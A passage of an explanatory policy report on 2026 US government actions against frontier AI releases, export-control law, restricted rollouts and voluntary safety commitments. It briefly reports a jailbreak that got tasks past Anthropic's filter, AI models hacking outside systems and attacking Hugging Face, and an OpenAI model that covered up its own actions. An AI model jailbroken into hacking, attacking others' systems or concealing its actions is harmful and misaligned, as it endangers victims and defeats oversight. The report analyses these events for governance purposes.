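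Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that officials would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, denied to a House committee that the letter was a reaction to Amazon's warning. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

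Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new model.

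Two weeks later Anthropic published its comparison of Fable with other models in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable finding. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

The two sides mostly agree on what Amazon's researchers did but disagree on how much it mattered. Anthropic has the better evidence on the second question. A jailbreak adds little danger if it only gives an attacker what a downloadable model already offers, and Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read the report, also took Anthropic's side. But Anthropic ran the comparison with downloadable models itself, and the result doesn't fully answer a worry that officials could reasonably have had on 12 June. A trick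 that gets one blocked task past a filter might get others past it too, and nobody could have ruled that out in an afternoon.

The government's own testers may not have shared the alarm. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Kessler named CAISI when the committee asked who assesses such risks. Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of CAISI's findings, because the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

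Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. Sacks mentioned a choice between repairing the flaw and withdrawing the models, while the company's side recalls only the demand to take the models down. Anthropic built a repair in under three weeks, so a request with a deadline of several days might have achieved the same result, though the company may have worked faster because its best product was off the market.

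A ban on foreigners was an odd response to the jailbreak, since an American criminal could have used it too. The order kept Americans out only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

Some people suspected that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Hegseth celebrated the order and that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Allies of the administration deny a connection. The warning came from Amazon, which had money at stake in Anthropic, and OpenAI faced limits of its own within two weeks. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation covers only the actions of February and March, so the suspicion about the June order is understandable but unproven.

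### The two provisions behind the letter

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company it now needs a licence for a given export. Such a letter takes effect immediately and can stay confidential, and officials don't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. The department had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, but Kessler told the committee that an is-informed letter doesn't need their approval, and this one didn't go through an interagency review.

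Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for finding such a risk. But Lutnick's order covered every foreign person in every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Officials could answer that a Russian intelligence officer can pose as a customer in Toronto, but that is a reason to check customers there more carefully and hardly a reason to restrict all of them.

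The second ground, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the statute's next paragraph and, if not, why it was allowed to skip that process. The word "interim" gives the department some support, since a temporary control would be of little use if officials had to finish a long process first. But Lutnick's order was to last "until further notice", which weakens that argument.

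### Whether using a model is an export

Neither provision helps the department unless Anthropic was exporting something. Suppose a French engineer works in Boston on a temporary visa. If her employer gives her the source code of a controlled program, the law treats this as an export to France although nothing has left Boston. This is a deemed export, and it requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Now she asks Fable to correct a payroll program. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control:

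| Possible target | Does the engineer receive it? | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No, they stay on Anthropic's servers | A control would mostly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| Dangerous answers, such as exploits | Only if she asks and the filters fail | Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | She uses it but receives only answers | The department has not treated remote use of software as an export |

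The Commerce Department's own past statements are the main obstacle to treating access to Fable as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. An engineer who uses Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

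For users abroad, the closest comparison is cloud software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau said that a foreigner who uses a program on an American server has not received an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. By that reasoning, a programmer in Lyon who uses Fable has not received an export of Fable. The bureau can change its position, but many companies have relied on those opinions, and a private letter to one company does not warn the others.

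The government's best reply is that access to Fable's answers hands over the technology bit by bit, because the answers can be used for distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing the answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and that people can hardly read. The rule on deemed exports expressly excludes object code from what counts as a release, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with Fable a release.

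This is a good reading of the rules but a weaker description of the risk, since American agencies say that companies in China are already distilling US models on an industrial scale. But distilling a model takes a huge number of its answers, so the government could have asked Anthropic to limit suspicious accounts, and the engineer in Boston could have kept working on her payroll program.

Anthropic could also have invoked the regulations' exception for published, widely available software, because Fable was on sale to hundreds of millions of people. But the exception is meant for software that people can obtain and pass on freely. It would protect an open-weight model much better than Fable, and it would hardly protect Mythos, which only chosen partners could use. It also fits badly with Anthropic's best argument, which is that using Fable reveals nothing of the model. If that is true, selling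 access to Fable has not published the model.

The House of Representatives seems to have thought that the department lacked power over remote use. On 12 January it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). The bill would let the bureau regulate remote access as well as exports, if the use of an item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The Senate had not passed it by 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging support. A vote in one chamber doesn't prove what the existing law means, because legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency already has, but the bureau's own opinions also suggest that the department lacked power over remote use.

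The administration had no obviously better statute. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services for Russia, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

So the department probably could not lawfully stop ordinary foreign customers from using Fable. It had a much stronger case for controlling the weights, or for blocking accounts linked to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Rozenshtein, however, considers the government's authority at least plausible on its face. A judge might also have left the order in place while the case went on. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic because it gave more weight to the military's needs during a conflict than to one company's financial losses (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label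 as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

### A lawsuit without a ruling

One customer did go to court. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Fable became available again eight days later and Legion dropped the case, so no judge ruled on any of these questions. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

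The next plaintiff may also fail to get a ruling, because officials can withdraw an order within weeks and a court usually needs longer than that to decide a new question of law. The developer stands to lose the most from the order, but it also has the strongest incentive to settle.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to release the model to a small group first. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

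About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which responded to them. The company had expected to release the model in stages, but had not expected to need approval for each customer. It said this approval process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them.

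Officials thought the model was about as capable as Mythos. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had found the beginnings of exploits in Firefox and Chrome but had not produced a working exploit (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). But in Z.ai's later tests, Sol did almost as well as Fable 5 on ExploitBench, so officials had some reason to treat the two alike.

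CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the first customers got it. A White House official rejected the phrase "green light" in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release are entirely up to the company.

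### The unpublished framework

OpenAI had accepted the limits as a stopgap until the government finished its testing framework. The framework was ready by its deadline of 1 August, and the White House invited companies to discuss it on 4 August. But officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

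The review framework was still secret in September, when a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The White House was leaving open-weight models out of the testing programme, so their developers needed the rules less urgently. But a start-up planning its first strong hosted model would need them and would have to guess what its larger competitors already knew.

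Outsiders also don't know how officials choose the customers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counted roughly 100 approved organisations in August and found no published criteria for approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly approve the Republican National Committee for early access before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a case, but if the rules are secret, outsiders would be unable to detect one.

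### Permission in practice

Many critics call all this de facto licensing, including the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser. Ball says the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. The White House replies that testing is voluntary and that the June order rules out mandatory licences.

The White House is right about the order, but whether consent is needed in practice depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. Anthropic refused on the morning of 12 June and was under an export order by the evening. OpenAI, which had watched this happen, agreed. One refusal is limited evidence, and Anthropic's model was already on sale while OpenAI's was not. But officials have described the June export order as something they could repeat. One told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above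 would have to go through the administration. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway.

That answer is hard to reconcile with the statement that developers need no permission. For models as strong as Mythos, the critics were right about June and July, but it is less clear whether they are still right. OpenAI delayed Astra in August because of its own safety tests, but Axios has also reported that the NSA sometimes slows the development of unreleased models. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is acting out of its own caution or at an official's request.

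The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and De Mooy considers a security review before release reasonable in principle, but both object to how officials went about it. Anthropic and OpenAI had no published criteria, no timetable for a decision and no right of appeal, all of which an ordinary licence would provide. The informality also protects the government, because an open licensing system would probably need clear authorisation from Congress, while a request is very hard to challenge.

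### What published rules or a judge could settle

De Mooy wants the government to publish which abilities trigger a review, how long it can last, who gets early access and why, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. Officials could do this without publishing their tests. Encryption export rules used to specify key lengths openly while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could similarly announce that they review any model that writes working exploits for hardened browsers, and keep secret which browser flaws they test it on. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security also has a temporary control category, 0Y521, in which it could publish a threshold for all developers instead of sending a letter to one.

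The executive order limits early government access to 30 days but sets no rule for what follows if officials still have doubts about the model. Such a rule would largely settle the argument about licensing. If the developer had to wait for approval, it would need the government's consent. Under the rule De Mooy recommends, it would not need consent, because it could go ahead unless officials invoked a named legal power and gave reasons.

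A court could decide whether remote use of a model counts as a release, and whether a rule about military intelligence in a few countries can justify a worldwide ban. If the government lost on the first point, it could no longer use this kind of letter to stop foreigners from using a hosted model, unless Congress passed a law like the Remote Access Security Act. If it won, any American company that sells cloud software to foreign customers could receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

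A ruling on the letter would not cover what happened to OpenAI. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge, and a customer left off the list would struggle to prove that an official rather than the company had excluded it.

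## Do voluntary commitments hold?

No federal statute specifies when a developer must withhold a model that can hack, and the government's power to order this is doubtful. Most of the restraint American developers showed in 2026 therefore depended on promises they could withdraw. Six companies made a new set of promises at the White House on 29 September, three years after an earlier set. Companies find such promises harder to keep once a competitor starts taking their customers.

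### A payoff table for two developers

Suppose developers A and B each finish a model that writes working exploits. Each can release its model to everyone immediately or hold it back by giving it only to chosen defenders for six months. In this example, with invented numbers, each earns 6 if both hold back. A company that releases alone takes customers worth 4 from the other. Releasing costs a company 2 in lawsuits and repairs after attacks, and costs its competitor 1 because the public trusts all AI developers less.

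| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| A releases | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B holds back, A earns 8 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 3 by releasing and 1 by waiting. A gains 2 by releasing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore release and earn 3, although each would have earned 6 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A conscientious company can still wait, but it may earn only 1, and its investors may not put up with that for long.

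A penalty can change the result. If a company that breaks its promise is caught with probability *p* and fined *F*, it does better to wait when *p* × *F* is greater than 2. A fine of 5 is enough if auditors catch half of all breaches, but if they catch one in ten, the fine must exceed 20. An audit without a penalty changes nothing in this model, unless customers or investors punish the company themselves.

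Shared standards can make companies wait. If banks and governments buy only models that meet a common standard, a company that releases early might take customers worth 1 instead of 4. Releasing alone then earns 5, less than the 6 from waiting, so no fine is needed. Anthropic's strategy relies on this kind of pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also accepts that commercial competition pushes companies the other way.

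Developers also compete again with every new model. If A releases early once, B can do the same from then on, so A gains 2 now and loses 3 in each later round. A does at least as well by waiting if it values each round at 40 per cent or more of the one before. But B can respond only if it notices that A broke its promise, which is easy with a public release and hard with a test inside A's offices. A third developer that never promised anything can also take customers from both.

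The table assumes that the two models are equally good. A company six months ahead of everyone else loses little by waiting, because nobody can sell its customers an equal product. Restraint in a close race is therefore better evidence that a promise will last.

### From the 2023 pledges to the 2026 accord

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to President Biden. Eight more followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). O'Brien and Miller reported that the July pledges were meant to address risks immediately while the administration pushed Congress to pass laws.

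President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceX's AI division) signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which uses the Trump administration's new term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had made the 2023 pledges.

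The table compares the accord's wording with the earlier pledges. The wording is from The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, and the summaries of the earlier pledges are from O'Brien and Miller and The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

| | 2023 pledges | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Test models before commercial release and protect their weights | Monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking in unintended ways |
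| Internal checking team | No equivalent | A team ensures that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| External auditor | Independent experts do part of the security testing | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work |
| Board committee | No equivalent | Independent directors receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems |
| Disclosure | Report flaws and risks to the public, and share information with governments and researchers | No equivalent |

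The accord's clause on internal controls is broader because it covers unreleased models, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. But it is limited to "unintended" access, so it probably doesn't apply when an approved customer, or the NSA, deliberately uses a model to break into a network.

The internal team could help with failures like OpenAI's in June, when responders understood an alert but let the test go on. A separate team responsible for getting problems fixed might have objected. But the accord does not give the team the power to stop a test.

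The auditor's task has also changed since 2023, when outside experts were to look for dangers in the models. The accord's auditor checks whether the company's own controls work, which is a useful addition because testing a model can't show whether anyone at the company responds to alarms. Sanger (2026) reports that the companies agreed to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle, but the accord's text includes no promise of either embedding or whistleblowing. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that they have not fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

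A board committee will make it harder for managers to bury an auditor's warning. But the accord doesn't specify what directors must do about a serious problem, as National Law Review points out. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. The companies have promised more checking but less disclosure than in 2023, although California law now requires some of the disclosure they left out.

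Neither set of promises includes a penalty for breaking them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known pledges alone would not be enough and had followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked. Neither set covers who gets access to a restricted model, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and still choose its customers freely.

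### The milestones of 3 December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by that date, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters.

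The companies can meet these dates without much checking. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board committee meets, and the standards it needs may not exist until that same day. The first board review will therefore probably take place without a completed audit.

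The accord also doesn't specify who counts as independent, what auditors may see, how they should test or whom they must tell. A developer could meet the December milestone by hiring a consultancy that already earns most of its income from that developer, letting two consultants read documents for a week and keeping their report secret. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so these could differ widely, which would do little to change competitors' incentives.

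The task force could fill some of these gaps. It adopted its charter in October and set itself a 120-day deadline, which should fall in February (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has not yet explained what it would do about such a failure.

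### Models held back without a legal duty

Anthropic showed real restraint in April when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, which no law required. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic was ahead for part of that time, so it had less to lose by waiting than a company tied with a competitor would have. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on some tests within weeks, so Anthropic had more to lose by waiting in the later months.

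OpenAI has also held models back. It delayed Astra in August, and Sanger reports that it stopped work on GPT-6.1 Astra around the end of September because the model too often covered up its own actions. A successor was on sale by November, so OpenAI probably lost some weeks of work but not its place among the leaders.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more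 than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research how to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

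Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. In its share prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, which it then presented as a safety measure in November. This disclosure helps Anthropic's case more than it hurts it, because a company that lies to investors risks being sued, so the delay was probably real. But in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, and no competitor has to wait.

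The pause in general release is easier to check, since anyone can see whether Anthropic puts a new frontier model on sale. But the company decides when its filters are good enough, and it had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the setbacks in launching models "costly delays". Outsiders will be able to judge how much the delay hurts Anthropic if OpenAI or Google releases a stronger model while Anthropic is still waiting.

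### A withdrawn promise and three dismissals

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people have since signed a statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, 2026). The statement's organiser, the Center for AI Safety, cites the decision to drop the commitments.

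The payoff table shows why a company might do this. A unilateral promise commits A to earning 1 whenever B releases, while a promise to wait only if B waits too avoids that loss. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June, was conditional on every competitor doing the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one competitor would always refuse. That goes too far, since conditional promises can work if companies can verify one another's conduct, but in June they had no way to do that.

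Anthropic delayed a training run nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, and it may well be as cautious as before. But a hospital or a foreign government can no longer tell from the company's policy when it will pause, and has to trust the company's judgement each time.

On 9 October, ten days after signing the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

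The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both may be partly true. The researchers could have broken a rule that OpenAI had good reason to enforce, and their colleagues could still have become more careful about what they tell evaluators. Such caution would matter for the accord whatever the reason for the firings, because an outside auditor depends on employees to tell it which documents to request, and the accord does not protect employees who help auditors.

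Basu also cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If the report is correct, an internal team with no power over those executives would not have been enough.

### The Federal Trade Commission and broken promises

A voluntary promise may become enforceable once a company makes it in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the commission could therefore punish developers that break their promises in the accord.

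The argument works best for specific claims. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor was checking its controls but had never hired one, the FTC could argue that the claim misled them about something that mattered to them. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". Cato asks who would decide whether controls are robust, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action.

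The day after the signing, a senior official confirmed that the FTC had opened a broad investigation of AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Five days earlier, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches could also apply to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. That power would be useful because it doesn't depend on a company having promised anything.

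Deception law leaves a large gap, however, because it applies to false statements, and a company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it may have deceived nobody. Anthropic's decision in February would be hard to challenge for that reason. Strict enforcement could even encourage companies to promise less or use vaguer words. Deception law also cannot hold a developer to a commitment it never signed. For a first deceptive claim, the FTC usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order.

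To show that a practice is unfair rather than deceptive, the FTC must prove substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Ferguson took a narrow view of this power in 2024. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson dissented when the commission penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he thought a developer should not be liable merely because others could misuse a general tool. The FTC later set aside its order against Rytr, according to DiResta in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. It still pursues companies that make deceptive claims about their AI products.

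Politics may limit enforcement further. Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December milestones with the companies, so he might have to enforce terms he helped arrange. Cato warns that the accord does not limit how the government may punish a company, which leaves officials free to target companies they dislike. That fear is reasonable given what Judge Lin found about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

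Competition law also makes it risky for developers to agree on shared limits. When competitors agree to delay their products, they restrict what customers can buy, even if they do it for safety. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that AI companies have asked for antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit development, and that FTC Chair Ferguson doubts their sincerity. The signers may be able to share testing methods with little legal risk, but an agreement to hold back every model above a certain hacking ability, which would help defenders more, would be much riskier.

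### Conduct to look for in 2027

By early January, each company should be able to name its auditor and say who pays it, what other work it does for the company, and whether it can examine unreleased models. By February, outsiders should be able to read and compare the minimum standards. A company that keeps all of this secret might still have good controls, but outsiders would have no reason to believe it does.

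The audits will be more credible once they report a problem, because after the incidents of 2026, six clean reports would suggest that the auditors are weak. The strongest evidence that the accord works would be a developer delaying a release because of an auditor's finding while a competitor is already selling an equally good model. In the payoff table, that developer accepts a payoff of 1 when it could have had 3. If every launch goes ahead on schedule whatever the auditors find, the accord has not changed what companies do.

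The number of reported incidents will be a poor guide, because better monitoring finds more of them. A more useful measure would be how long a company takes to notice that its model has attacked someone and to tell the victim. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its cases. If the delay fell to hours at all six companies, and outside auditors confirmed the dates, their controls would have improved.

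One of the signers will probably miss a deadline or break a promise during the year. If the White House likes that company, the FTC's response will help show whether the commitments hold. It will also matter whether Microsoft and Amazon sign, and whether the current signers stay once an auditor asks for something expensive.
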